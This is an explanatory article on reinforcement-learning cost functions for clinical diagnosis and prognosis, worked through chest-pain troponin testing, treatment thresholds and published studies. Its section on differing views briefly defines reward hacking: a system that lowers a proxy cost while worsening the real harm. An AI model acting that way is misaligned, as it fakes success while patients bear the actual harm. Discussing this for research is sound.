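# Reinforcement learning for clinical diagnosis and prognosis: how cost functions trade missed disease against resource use

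## Diagnosis as a sequence of costly decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards or costs that follow them. In diagnosis, researchers use it to train systems that decide which test to order next, when to stop testing, and what to conclude about the patient. The designers supply a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each way a case can go, and training searches for the behaviour with the lowest average cost. Tests take money and time, but skipping them can leave disease undetected, so the system's behaviour depends heavily on how the cost function weighs missed disease against the resources used for testing.

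In machine learning, the general task of choosing, case by case, which costly measurements to make before a prediction is called active feature acquisition. In *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) trace the problem to medical expert systems such as Pathfinder, from the early 1990s, and to decision trees that took the cost of each measurement into account. They credit a 2011 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues with first connecting it to reinforcement learning.

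### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department after an hour of chest pain. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification of patients* (McDermott, Kimenai and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of emergency visits for chest pain at more than 15 million a year in Europe and the United States. The doctor knows the man's age, his account of the pain and that his electrocardiogram shows nothing alarming. She is worried about a myocardial infarction, or heart attack.

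She has three choices. She can order a test, most likely for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. She can commit to a diagnosis, and either treat him for an infarction or send him home. Or she can defer, and ask a cardiologist to take the case. An automated system defers by handing the case to a clinician. If she orders the test, she faces the same choices again when the result comes back, knowing a little more and having spent some time and money.

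Hospitals already follow written rules for this sequence of decisions. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Under the European Society of Cardiology's 0/1-hour pathway, staff measure troponin on arrival and again an hour later, then sort patients into a rule-out zone, a rule-in zone or an observation zone between the two. For patients in the observation zone, the guidelines recommend another sample at three hours and possibly a scan of the heart or its arteries. A reinforcement-learning system would have to find its own rules instead of following ones written by experts.

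### States, actions and a hidden disease

The standard mathematical model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). Each of its parts has a counterpart in the clinic.

The state is what the doctor knows so far. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2005) defines it as the set of results already observed, which starts empty and gains one entry with each test. An action is a test or a final diagnosis, or deferral if the system can hand cases over. A transition is the step from one state to the next. If the doctor orders a troponin test, the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible result for a patient with this history. Every action has a cost, such as the price of a test or the harm of a wrong diagnosis. Many papers use reward instead, which is cost with the sign reversed.

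A policy is the rule that maps each state to the next action. It is separate from the test itself, though the two are easy to confuse. In British data from McDermott and colleagues, 60,707 patients at 13 hospitals had troponin levels low enough to count as low-risk. Emergency departments discharged 65.8% of them overall, but the rate ranged from 26.8% at one hospital to 93.5% at another. The patients and their other findings differed between sites, but with a range this wide, the hospitals were very likely following different policies on the same kind of result.

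The state leaves out the one thing the doctor most wants to know. Whether the man's artery is blocked is a fact about him from the moment he walks in, but nobody can read it directly. Aronsson and colleagues therefore begin with a partially observable MDP, whose full state includes the true disease and the results of tests that nobody has run yet. They then replace the unknown part with a belief, a probability for each possibility given the results so far. When a test $a$ returns the result $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief about the disease $y$:

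$$p(y \mid x_S, x_a = o) = \frac{p(x_a = o \mid x_S, y)\; p(y \mid x_S)}{p(x_a = o \mid x_S)}$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the results observed so far. A result that is common in people with the disease and rare in others raises the probability of disease. In a 2017 study by Sandoval and colleagues, tabulated by Hatherley and colleagues, 10.4% of patients had an infarction, compared with about 0.4% of those whose first troponin was below 2 nanograms per litre. Because the observed results determine the belief, they can serve as the state, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for active feature acquisition, uses the same conversion.

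The problem is still large after the conversion. If each of ten tests either has not been ordered or has one of three possible results, there are just over a million states, so real systems have to approximate.

Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich acknowledge that their version assumes a test does not affect the patient, its result arrives before the next decision, and repeating it would give the same answer. The last two assumptions do not hold for chest pain. The 0/1-hour pathway repeats the troponin test because the level rises after an infarction, and in a busy department the second sample can be due before the laboratory has returned the first result. A designer can fix part of this by adding the time to the state and treating the one-hour sample as a separate test, but this further increases the number of states.

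### Two kinds of error

A missed case, or false negative, is a patient who has the disease but is told he does not, or is treated as if he does not. A false alarm, or false positive, is a patient without the disease whom doctors treat as if he had it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or policy catches, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test or policy correctly clears. The pre-test probability is the chance, before the result is known, that a patient has the disease.

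For the 0/1-hour pathway, Hatherley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a pooled sensitivity of 99.1% for ruling infarction out and a pooled specificity of 94.0% for ruling it in. The number of patients misclassified at these accuracies depends on the pre-test probability. In the British cohort, 3.6% of patients had an infarction at that visit. If the pooled figures held for 10,000 such patients, about 3 of the 360 with an infarction would be ruled out, and about 578 of the 9,640 without one would be ruled in. Even if all the other patients with an infarction were ruled in, they would make up fewer than four in ten of those ruled in. This is a rough estimate, because the accuracy figures come from studies in which infarction was mostly more common. Still, the one randomised trial of the 0/1-hour pathway in the review, where 4% of patients died or had an infarction within 30 days, found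 that 38.2% of those ruled in had such an event.

Moving a cut-off exchanges one kind of harm for another. In the Sandoval study, a cut-off of 2 nanograms per litre cleared 27% of patients after a single blood test, with a sensitivity of 98.8%. A cut-off of 5 cleared 50%, but sensitivity fell to 94.7%. Among the 170 patients with an infarction, the lower cut-off missed about 2 and the higher one about 9, but the higher one spared almost twice as many people a second blood test and a longer wait. Choosing between them requires someone to judge how bad a missed infarction is, which no statistical method can determine.

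### What is wrong now, and what will happen

Diagnosis concerns what is wrong with the patient now, while prognosis concerns what will happen to the patient and when. The two can differ even within a single data set. McDermott and colleagues recorded an infarction at the first visit in 3.6% of patients, and death or a later infarction within 30 days in 3.7%. These percentages are similar but measure different outcomes. Among the 60,707 low-risk patients, 277 had the 30-day outcome, and only 18 of them had a further infarction. Most of the rest died, some of causes unrelated to the heart. A low troponin result largely settled whether a patient was having an infarction, but left much uncertainty about what would happen over the next 30 days.

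Diagnosis and prognosis also differ in their costs. A wrong diagnosis is an error at one moment, so its cost can be a single number. A forecast can be right about the event but wrong about the date, and a warning a day before a collapse is less useful than one a month before. A prognostic system also has to decide when to check the patient again, which adds a cost for every interval between checks.

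### The mixed cost

Put the harms of the chest-pain case into one formula and the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(a_t) + C_{\text{miss}}\,M + C_{\text{false}}\,F + C_{\text{wait}}\,W + C_{\text{defer}}\,D\Big]$$

The sum adds up the cost $c(a_t)$ of each test. $M$ equals 1 if the system misses the disease and 0 otherwise, and $F$ and $D$ are defined the same way for a false alarm and a deferral. $W$ is the time the patient waits. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over possible patients and their possible results under policy $\pi$. "Mixed cost function" is a working label for any objective of this kind, not an established term.

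Each part comes in its own unit.

| Part of the cost | In the chest-pain case | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Troponin samples, scans | Money; also blood drawn, radiation, discomfort |
| Missed case | An infarction sent home | Deaths, or years of healthy life lost |
| False alarm | Treatment for an infarction that is not there | Side effects, needless procedures, days in a bed |
| Delay | Waiting for the second sample | Hours |
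| Deferral | A cardiologist's review | Minutes of a specialist's time |

The weights $C$ convert different kinds of loss into a common unit. If the total is in pounds, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is in pounds per missed infarction, and somebody has to choose its value. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change the best policy. The cardiologist can also be wrong, and a flat deferral charge for her time doesn't account for her errors.

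Published objectives fill in this form differently. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich allow a separate cost for every pairing of the diagnosis given and the disease present, so a missed case can have a much higher cost than a false alarm. They require all costs to share one numerical scale, which need not be money. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning*, add the accumulated cost of testing to a measure of prediction error. They treat the costs as "pre-calibrated" to the scale of that error, so someone must decide how to weigh testing against error before the method is applied. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, a method for training language models to diagnose step by step, give one point for a correct diagnosis and subtract charges for the number of tests, their price and requests for unavailable tests. Every wrong diagnosis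 scores zero before those charges, so missing a heart attack is penalized no more than misnaming a muscle strain.

### How a program finds a policy

A reinforcement-learning program starts with a poor policy and improves it by trial. The trials can take place in a simulator. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built artificial cases in which the patient's condition is hidden, each question has a cost and a fixed program supplies the answers. The alternative is to learn from past hospital records, because, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out, trying out a new policy on patients is often infeasible or unethical. One common family of methods maintains an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total cost still to come if the program takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well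 as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[c + \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the cost $c$ just incurred to the lowest estimate in the new state $s'$. The step size $\eta$ controls how far each correction goes. The improved policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, and the cycle repeats. This procedure is called Q-learning, and its basic form reaches the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state. Learning from clinical records does not meet this condition, because they contain only what clinicians chose to do. Other methods adjust the probabilities of the policy's actions directly, and the recent work on language models mostly uses these.

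An ordinary classifier is simpler to train, because it receives the same set of inputs for every patient and learns only to predict a label. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this single-step prediction with a chain of decisions in which each affects the next. In an example from Aronsson and colleagues, one measurement reveals which of twenty others matters for a particular patient. To be accurate for everyone, a classifier with fixed inputs needs all twenty-one measurements, while a sequential policy needs only two for each patient. The order of testing also matters for a policy, but not for a classifier, because a cheap early test can make an expensive one unnecessary.

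Most medical reinforcement learning concerns treatment, such as choosing fluid doses for patients with sepsis. Treatment is meant to change the patient's condition, whereas a diagnostic test is meant to change only what the doctor knows. This makes the transitions simpler, but it also means a test is worth its cost only if some result could change what the doctor does next.

### Four views of the cost, and what divides them

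A proxy cost is a measurable cost that designers train a system to reduce in place of the harm they care about. A system that lowers the proxy cost while making the real harm worse is reward hacking. Distribution shift is a difference in patients, tests or practice between training and use. It also affects fixed rules. A Scottish troponin pathway had a sensitivity of about 98% where its developers tested it, but only 90% in one of two American cohorts that Hatherley and colleagues describe.

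Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich represent the view that designers should put every harm on one scale and minimise the expected total. Others doubt that anyone can defend a single weight for a missed infarction relative to a blood test. They would leave the weight open and map the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy misses fewer cases without using more resources, so that clinicians can choose among them. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018) took a step in this direction by keeping several goals separate during training. A hospital might prefer a guarantee, in which case the designer caps the rate of missed cases, say at one infarction in every two hundred, and minimises resource use under that cap. Murphy and Saenz, like Peng and colleagues, think the main difficulty is the timing of the feedback. A score for the final answer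 alone does not distinguish a careful work-up from a lucky guess, so they also reward the work-up itself.

Part of the dispute is about whether the cost function reflects what matters to patients, a question that is equally pressing whether researchers set prices or reward intermediate steps. The dispute also concerns what researchers can establish from hospital records about a testing policy that no hospital has followed. The last question is whether a learned policy stays safe when patients, tests or practice change, since a price or cap chosen for one emergency department may not suit another.

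## Pricing every harm in one expected cost

People who want every harm on one scale point out that hospitals already weigh harms against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down. In the troponin study by Sandoval and colleagues, using the lower cut-off instead of the higher one caught about 7 more infarctions and kept about 376 more patients waiting for a second blood test, or roughly 54 second tests for each extra infarction caught. A hospital therefore acts as if a missed infarction is at least as bad as 54 extra blood tests and waits if it uses the lower cut-off, and at most as bad if it uses the higher one.

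Unstated trade-offs between tests and missed cases also tend to vary from place to place, and the variation does harm. Suppose one clinic stops testing when it would take 50 more tests to find one more case, while another continues until it would take 500. Moving 500 tests from the second clinic to the first would lose about one case and find up to ten. The same number of tests would miss fewer patients if both clinics used the same threshold. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalised this argument by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of a single number. Their theorem does not specify what that number should be for a missed infarction.

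### The treatment threshold

The simplest case is a clinician who has no test available and must either treat a patient or send him home. Let $p$ be the probability that he has the disease. $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the extra harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, compared with treating him, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the extra harm of treating a healthy patient, compared with leaving him alone. Sending him home has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and treating him has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Treatment is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which means when $p$ is above

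$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this threshold into clinical medicine in the 1970s. Many texts write the two costs as $C_{FP}$ for a false positive and $C_{FN}$ for a false negative. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the clinician should treat a patient with a 5% chance of disease.

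The formula can also be used to infer the relative harm of errors from a treatment threshold. A doctor who treats at a probability of 10% but not below it implicitly judges a missed case to be nine times as harmful as a false alarm. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Washton and Toma, 2026) uses this ratio to score screening programs by net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, with the latter multiplied by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. At a threshold of 10%, one false alarm offsets 0.111 of a correctly detected case.

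### A worked example

Now add a test. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and that the test costs 1 unit, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. A false alarm costs 5 units and a missed case costs 100. If the clinician tests everyone and treats those with a positive result, the expected cost per patient is

$$1 + (0.10 \times 0.10 \times 100) + (0.90 \times 0.20 \times 5) = 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9$$

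The table compares this with the two policies that use no test. In the last column, the cost of a missed case is left as a variable, $C$.

| Policy | Missed per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 | Cost per patient when a missed case costs 100 | Cost per patient at any price $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 100 | 0 | 10 | $0.1C$ |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 900 | 4.5 | $4.5$ |
| Test everyone | 10 | 180 | 2.9 | $1.9 + 0.01C$ |

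Testing has the lowest expected cost because a negative result changes the treatment decision. With these prices the treatment threshold $p^*$ is 4.8%, below the 10% probability of disease before testing, so a clinician with no test would treat everyone. A positive result raises the probability to 33%, and the patient is still treated. A negative result lowers it to 1.4%, below the threshold, and spares the patient the treatment. Excluding the price of the test, acting on the result lowers the expected cost from 4.5 to 1.9. The test is therefore worth up to 2.6 units, more than its price of 1.

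The best policy depends on $C$, the price of a missed case. Discharging everyone costs the same as testing everyone when $0.1C = 1.9 + 0.01C$, or $C \approx 21$. Testing everyone costs the same as treating everyone when $1.9 + 0.01C = 4.5$, or $C = 260$. Below 21, the best policy is to discharge everyone, which misses 100 patients in every 1,000. Between 21 and 260, it is to test everyone, which misses 10. Above 260, it is to treat everyone, including 900 healthy people in every 1,000.

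A small change of price can therefore change the policy abruptly. The program never tests at a price of 20 but always tests at 22, and its policy then stays the same as the price rises almost twelvefold to 259. This is because the cost of each policy is a straight line in $C$, and the program chooses the policy whose line is lowest. Except at the exact prices where lines cross, it never chooses a compromise such as testing every second patient, which would miss 55 in 1,000. A real work-up offers many more policies, so the policy still changes in steps, but the steps are usually smaller.

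Near a crossing point, two policies can have almost the same average cost even though one misses far more patients. At a price of 22 per missed patient, discharging everyone costs 2.20 per patient and testing everyone costs 2.12, but discharging everyone misses ten times as many patients.

### Planning a sequence of tests

Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich extend this calculation to any number of tests. In each state $s$, meaning each set of results so far, the policy can give a diagnosis now or order another test. The lowest expected cost from that state onwards, $V^*(s)$, is the cheaper of the two:

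$$V^*(s) = \min\Big\{\min_f \sum_y P(y \mid s)\,MC(f,y),\;\; \min_x \Big[C(x) + \sum_v P(x = v \mid s)\,V^*(s \cup \{x = v\})\Big]\Big\}$$

$MC(f,y)$ is the cost of giving the diagnosis $f$ to a patient whose true condition is $y$. $C(x)$ is the cost of a test $x$ that the patient has not yet had, and $v$ is a possible result of that test. The formula is a form of the Bellman equation, in which the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can come next. A program can start with the states where no tests remain and work back to the state with no test results.

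Their example is a policy for diagnosing diabetes. Measuring body mass index costs 1 and an insulin test costs 22.78. The policy measures body mass index first and diagnoses the half of patients with a low index as healthy, at an expected misdiagnosis cost of 10. The other half have the insulin test. Of these, 80% get a result that leads to a diagnosis with an expected misdiagnosis cost of 24, and the rest get a result that leads to one with an expected cost of 20. The insulin branch therefore costs $22.78 + 0.8 \times 24 + 0.2 \times 20 = 45.98$, and the whole policy costs $1 + 0.5 \times 45.98 + 0.5 \times 10 = 28.99$. A second policy gives every patient the same diagnosis as the first but starts with the insulin test, and it costs 40.14. The misdiagnosis costs are the same, so the second policy costs more because it gives everyone the expensive test.

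The number of states grows quickly with the number of tests, so Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich used a search method called AO* instead of working back through every state. AO* builds the tree of decisions outwards from the start and keeps two cost estimates for each state. The optimistic estimate assumes that after the next test the policy will take only one more action, the one with the lowest cost, so it is never too high. The realistic estimate is the cost of the best complete policy found so far, so it is never too low. If the optimistic estimate for a test is higher than the cost of stopping, the program can ignore that test and everything that would follow it. The search ends when the two estimates are equal.

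The program plans with estimated probabilities rather than learning by trial, although the underlying Markov decision process is the same. It estimates each probability by counting the patients in the data whose results match the state. After several tests only a handful may match, and the search then finds policies that suit those few patients and do badly on new ones. One of several remedies tested, the Laplace correction, adds an imaginary patient for each possible outcome so that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. Another drops a branch if its optimistic cost falls within the margin of statistical error around its realistic cost.

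They compared seven methods on five public data sets covering liver disease, diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease, with between 267 and 768 patients in each. They randomly split each data set into training and test patients 20 times and tried five levels of misdiagnosis cost. No method was best everywhere, but only AO* with both remedies won more comparisons than it lost on all five data sets. A much faster method, which considers only the next test and assumes a diagnosis straight after it, came first on two data sets and last on two others. The method that ignored misdiagnosis costs when it built its policy lost more comparisons than it won on every data set. The researchers caution that the scores probably understate the role of chance because the random splits share patients.

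These results concern search methods and are little help in judging which policy would be good for patients, because the misdiagnosis costs did not come from medicine. Test costs existed for three of the data sets, and the researchers set every test cost in the other two at 1. None of the data sets gave a cost for a wrong diagnosis. Bayer-Zubek (2004), in *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search*, a shorter account of the work, writes that assigning these costs "is more difficult". The researchers chose five levels to keep the problem interesting rather than to estimate harm, so that the best policy at each level would order some tests but not all of them. They also required the two possible diagnoses, healthy and sick, to have equal expected costs before any test. This requirement fixes the ratio between the costs of the two errors. If a third of the patients in the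 data are sick, a missed case counts as exactly twice as bad as a false alarm, whatever the disease.

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a work-up with fixed stages. One of its examples uses the Cleveland heart-disease data, which Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich also used. The first stage is an assessment at rest, the second adds an exercise test, and the third adds imaging or an invasive procedure, with cumulative costs of 0, 0.02 and 0.06. Prediction is best after the third stage, but the total cost is 0.444 if the work-up stops after the second and 0.476 if it continues to the third. Subtracting the stage costs leaves 0.424 and 0.416, so the third stage reduces the harm of wrong decisions by 0.008 but adds 0.04 in stage costs.

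The paper describes these stage costs as illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If the third stage had added less than 0.008 to the burden, continuing to it would have been the better choice. The figures are also averages over all the patients. Imaging may well be worthwhile for some patients even if it is not for the average one, and a policy that decides patient by patient, like Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich's, can identify them.

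### When training sets the prices

In these examples a person set the costs before the computation began, but *Automated Medical Diagnosis based on Decision Theory and Learning from Cases* (Stensmo and Sejnowski, 1996) describes a system that adjusted some of them during training. The system also used the Cleveland data, which has 303 patients with one of four types of heart disease or none. It estimated the probability of each condition, then chose the question with the highest net value, which is the expected improvement in the diagnosis minus the cost of asking. It stopped when no question had a positive net value.

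The system needed a table of utilities to value a diagnosis. Each pairing of the diagnosis given and the disease present had a utility between 0 and 1. Stensmo and Sejnowski began with a crude table, modelled on the one in Pathfinder, that gave 1 if the diagnosis and the truth were both "healthy" or both some kind of heart disease, and 0 otherwise. They then adjusted the table by temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that compares successive predictions within a case and moves the earlier ones towards the later ones. The error at the end of a case therefore gradually corrects the values that guided the first questions.

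With the crude table, the system asked an average of 4.42 of the 13 possible questions. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility gave 130 errors, and choosing the most probable condition gave 89. After the adjustment, the error counts fell to 48 and 47, and the average number of questions rose to 6.33. The probability model made 46 errors when it had all 13 answers, so the adjusted system was almost as accurate with about half the questions.

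The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers adjusted and scored the system on the same 303 patients and describe no separate test set. Some of the 130 errors also came from the crude table itself, which gave full credit for mistaking one type of heart disease for another even though the error count treated this as a mistake.

The adjustment also changed what the utilities mean. The system looks only one question ahead, and Stensmo and Sejnowski relied on learning to compensate for this. The final utilities are therefore whatever values led the system to the right answers despite this limit, and a doctor who used them to judge which mistakes do more harm would be misled.

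At the University of Oxford, Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, derived rewards and penalties from the data in a different way. They were concerned that a classifier trained on very few sick patients can score well by labelling everyone healthy. They recast classification as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the program labels patients one at a time. A correct label earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, both inversely proportional to the number of patients in that class. Because a label doesn't affect which patient comes next, the researchers added an artificial consequence. Mislabelling a patient from a rare class ends the run, and with it any chance of further reward.

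One of their tasks was to detect COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of patients arriving at hospital. Training used one infected patient for every 20 others, so labelling an infected patient carried 20 times the reward or penalty of labelling an uninfected one. Leaving aside the early end of the run, this puts the treatment threshold at 1/21, the share of infected patients in the training data. Weighting by rarity sets the threshold equal to the prevalence for any disease. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich's condition of equal starting costs has the same effect.

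A disease's rarity is a poor guide to the harm of missing it. Under this rule, if COVID-19 became twice as common, the penalty for missing a case would roughly halve, though the patient would be just as ill. Missing a rare but harmless rash would carry a higher penalty than missing a common and deadly infarction. Yang and colleagues applied clinical judgement only after training, when they moved the decision threshold to reach a sensitivity of 0.9. At that setting, their method had the best combined scores for balanced performance at three of the four hospital trusts where they tested it, and established methods did better at the fourth. The program did not choose tests, since it received the same measurements for every patient.

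### How the price changes which model looks best

The cost assigned to each harm matters even if no model is trained on it, because it can determine which of several finished models a hospital should choose. Washton and Toma trained three classifiers on American survey data to identify people who had ever misused prescription opioids. Two were the same type of model, a collection of decision trees, but the untuned version flagged people at a predicted probability of 0.5 and the tuned version at 0.33. The third, RUSBoost, was trained on repeated samples with equal numbers of people who had and had not misused opioids. Of the 1,937 people in the test set, 226 had misused opioids.

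The table shows the total cost of each model's errors when a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs the amount in the column heading.

| Model | Missed cases | False alarms | Missed case costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 5 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned trees | 139 | 119 | 258 | 536 | 814 | 1,509 |
| RUSBoost | 118 | 170 | 288 | 524 | 760 | 1,350 |
| Tuned trees | 110 | 207 | 317 | 537 | 757 | 1,307 |

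The untuned model is the most accurate, and it also has the lowest expected cost as long as a missed case is weighted at less than about 2.4 false alarms. Washton and Toma conclude that the tuned model becomes the best choice once that weight passes about 3. The tuned model does overtake the untuned one there, but RUSBoost has a lower expected cost than both. By the paper's own counts, the tuned model has the lowest expected cost only when the weight exceeds about 4.6.

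Even that figure is uncertain, because it comes from dividing a difference of 37 false alarms by a difference of only 8 missed cases. If the tuned model had missed four more people, the crossing point would have been above 9. The confidence intervals for the two models' sensitivities also overlap widely, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a hospital that has settled on counting one missed case as five false alarms would have little reason to prefer either model.

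In a separate calculation, Washton and Toma gave a value to all four outcomes, including correct ones. The untuned model came first even when a missed case had ten times the disutility of a false alarm, whereas in the table it is the worst of the three at ten to one. The two ratios measure different things. Choosing between models depends on how much worse a missed case is than a detected one, and how much worse a false alarm is than a correct all-clear. Dividing the value of one error by the value of the other leaves out the correct outcomes, so the treatment threshold uses the differences between wrong and correct outcomes instead. Committee members who agree on "ten to one" may mean different things unless they specify which ratio they are using.

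The organisers of an international competition in 2022 set out a more detailed scheme of prices. Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023), in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*, describe the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, in which teams wrote programs to analyse heart sounds from 1,452 patients in Brazil, mostly children. In one task, the program decided which patients to refer to an expert for a full examination. Each use of the program cost 10 units, each treatment 10,000, and each missed or late treatment 50,000. The organisers gave expert screening a price that varied with demand. If a share $x$ of all patients goes to the expert, the cost of expert screening, averaged over every patient, is

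$$g(x) = 25 + 397x - 1718x^2 + 11296x^4$$

The organisers designed this curve for a clinic that works best when it sees a quarter of the patients. At that level each referral costs an average of 244 units. If everyone is referred, each referral costs 10,000.

Each additional referral adds more cost than the last, so the threshold for referring a child depends on how many other patients are being referred. Referring a sick child reduces the cost by 40,000 units, the difference between a missed treatment and a timely one. When a quarter of patients are already being referred to the expert, one more referral adds about 244 units, so it is worthwhile if the child has at least a 0.6% chance of abnormal heart function. When half are being referred, one more adds about 4,300 units, and the chance has to be at least 11%. A fixed cost for each false alarm cannot represent this dependence.

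The winning program's cost was 11,144 units per patient. Referring everyone would have cost 15,083, and two teams had exactly that score. The most accurate of the 39 officially ranked programs classified 62.1% of patients correctly but ranked 26th on cost, while the winner classified 60.2% correctly. The winner presumably missed fewer sick patients, which greatly lowers the total at these prices. Reyna and colleagues note that health-care costs are an imperfect proxy for health needs, and that each health system would have to refit the formula to its own circumstances.

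### Where the prices would come from

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the right costs to assign, and the evidence so far supports it. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich chose their costs to produce interesting problems, and Stensmo and Sejnowski call their question costs "somewhat arbitrarily assigned". Yang and colleagues derived theirs from how common each condition was. The PhysioNet organisers did try to describe a clinic, but they chose round numbers.

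The usual suggestion for pricing death is to ask people. Stensmo and Sejnowski describe a technique developed by the decision analyst Ron Howard, who asked people how much money they would want to accept a one-in-a-million chance of instant, painless death. He named this unit of risk the micromort. People's answers were fairly consistent at low levels of risk. The $20 per micromort that Stensmo and Sejnowski used came from a single person, in 1988 dollars, and held to within a factor of two. At that price, a million people who each accepted the risk would receive $20 million in total, and one of them would be expected to die.

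Other ways of valuing a death give very different figures. Washton and Toma cite the conventional American limit of $50,000 to $100,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. If a death takes away 20 healthy years, this limit implies a value of $1 million to $2 million, a tenth or less of the micromort figure. A designer could defend using either value.

Washton and Toma also illustrate swing weighting, a more structured procedure. Each expert gives 100 points to the measure that matters most, such as sensitivity, then scores the others by how valuable it would be to improve each from its worst plausible level to its best. The points are rescaled to add up to 1, which gives the weights. The example uses five invented experts, including an addiction specialist, a quality-improvement officer and a patient advocate. Their weights on sensitivity range from 0.29 to 0.61. The simple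 average is 0.44, and it rises to 0.52 when the addiction specialist, the primary-care doctor and the patient advocate are given more influence. Elicitation can show how much experts disagree, but someone still has to decide how much each expert's answers should count. The example is not evidence of how far real clinicians or patients would agree.

Prices also differ between patients. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich mention that the true cost of missing diabetes depends on the patient's age and how far the disease has progressed, and it can also grow with time, as it does in prognosis. They point out that their method could use a different price for each patient without becoming harder to compute. In the worked example, suppose a missed case costs 15 units for half the patients and 300 for the other half. The average price of 157.5 leads to testing everyone, at an average cost of about 3.5 per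 patient. But testing is not the best policy for either group, and discharging the first group and treating the second would lower the average cost to 3.0. Setting separate prices is as much a political problem as a technical one, because a hospital that gave older patients a lower price would have to defend that openly.

The better reply to the objection is to vary the cost assigned to a missed case and see whether the policy changes. In the worked example, testing everyone is the best policy at any cost from 30 to 250 units, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight should all still test everyone. If their estimates ran from 10 to 50 units, the choice of estimate would determine whether 100 patients in 1,000 are missed or only 10. More computation can't settle which estimate is right, so some researchers prefer to leave the cost open and show clinicians the whole frontier of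 possible policies.

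## Prognosis and follow-up: costs that grow with time

A fixed penalty for a missed case does not suit the follow-up of a cancer patient in remission, who may relapse at any time over the next several years. A relapse found a year after it starts probably does much more harm than one found after a month, so a late warning is a partial miss. The simplest way to penalize the delay is to add a fixed amount for each day between the start of the relapse and its discovery.

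More frequent checks shorten the delay, but each check also has a price. Suppose that relapses begin at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, that a check costs $c$ and always detects a relapse, and that each year of delay costs $d$. With a check every $T$ years, a relapse goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ years on average, so the yearly cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda d\,T}{2}$$

The expected cost per year is lowest when the interval between checks is $T = \sqrt{2c/(\lambda d)}$. If a check costs 1 unit ($c = 1$), one patient in five relapses each year ($\lambda = 0.2$) and a year of delay costs 40 units ($d = 40$), the best interval is six months. If a year of delay costs 160 units, it is three months. Quadrupling the cost of delay only halves the interval, so uncertainty about that cost matters less here than in a one-off decision, where a small change can switch the policy from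 testing nobody to testing everybody.

The formula makes three unrealistic assumptions: that checks never miss a relapse, that the doctor learns nothing between checks, and that harm builds up at a constant rate.

### Watching for a hidden change

Quickest detection is the statistical problem of noticing a hidden change soon after it happens. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the classical version in the 1960s, with radar in mind. An observer watches a noisy signal whose average shifts at an unknown moment, and decides when to raise the alarm. The penalty is fixed for an alarm before the shift and proportional to the delay for an alarm after it.

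In medicine, a doctor who suspects a change usually orders a test, and the test can miss the disease. De Angelis, Garg and Zhou (2022), in *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives*, add this complication. Their patient produces a free and continuous signal, such as temperature readings at home. The disease begins at a hidden moment $\theta$, and the signal then starts to drift. The doctor can order a test at any time for 1 unit. The test is always negative before the disease begins, and afterwards it is still negative with probability $\epsilon$. Testing continues until a result is positive, and the expected cost is

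$$\mathbb{E}\big[N + d\,(\tau_N - \theta)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of tests, $\tau_N$ is the time of the positive one, and $d$ is the price of a unit of delay.

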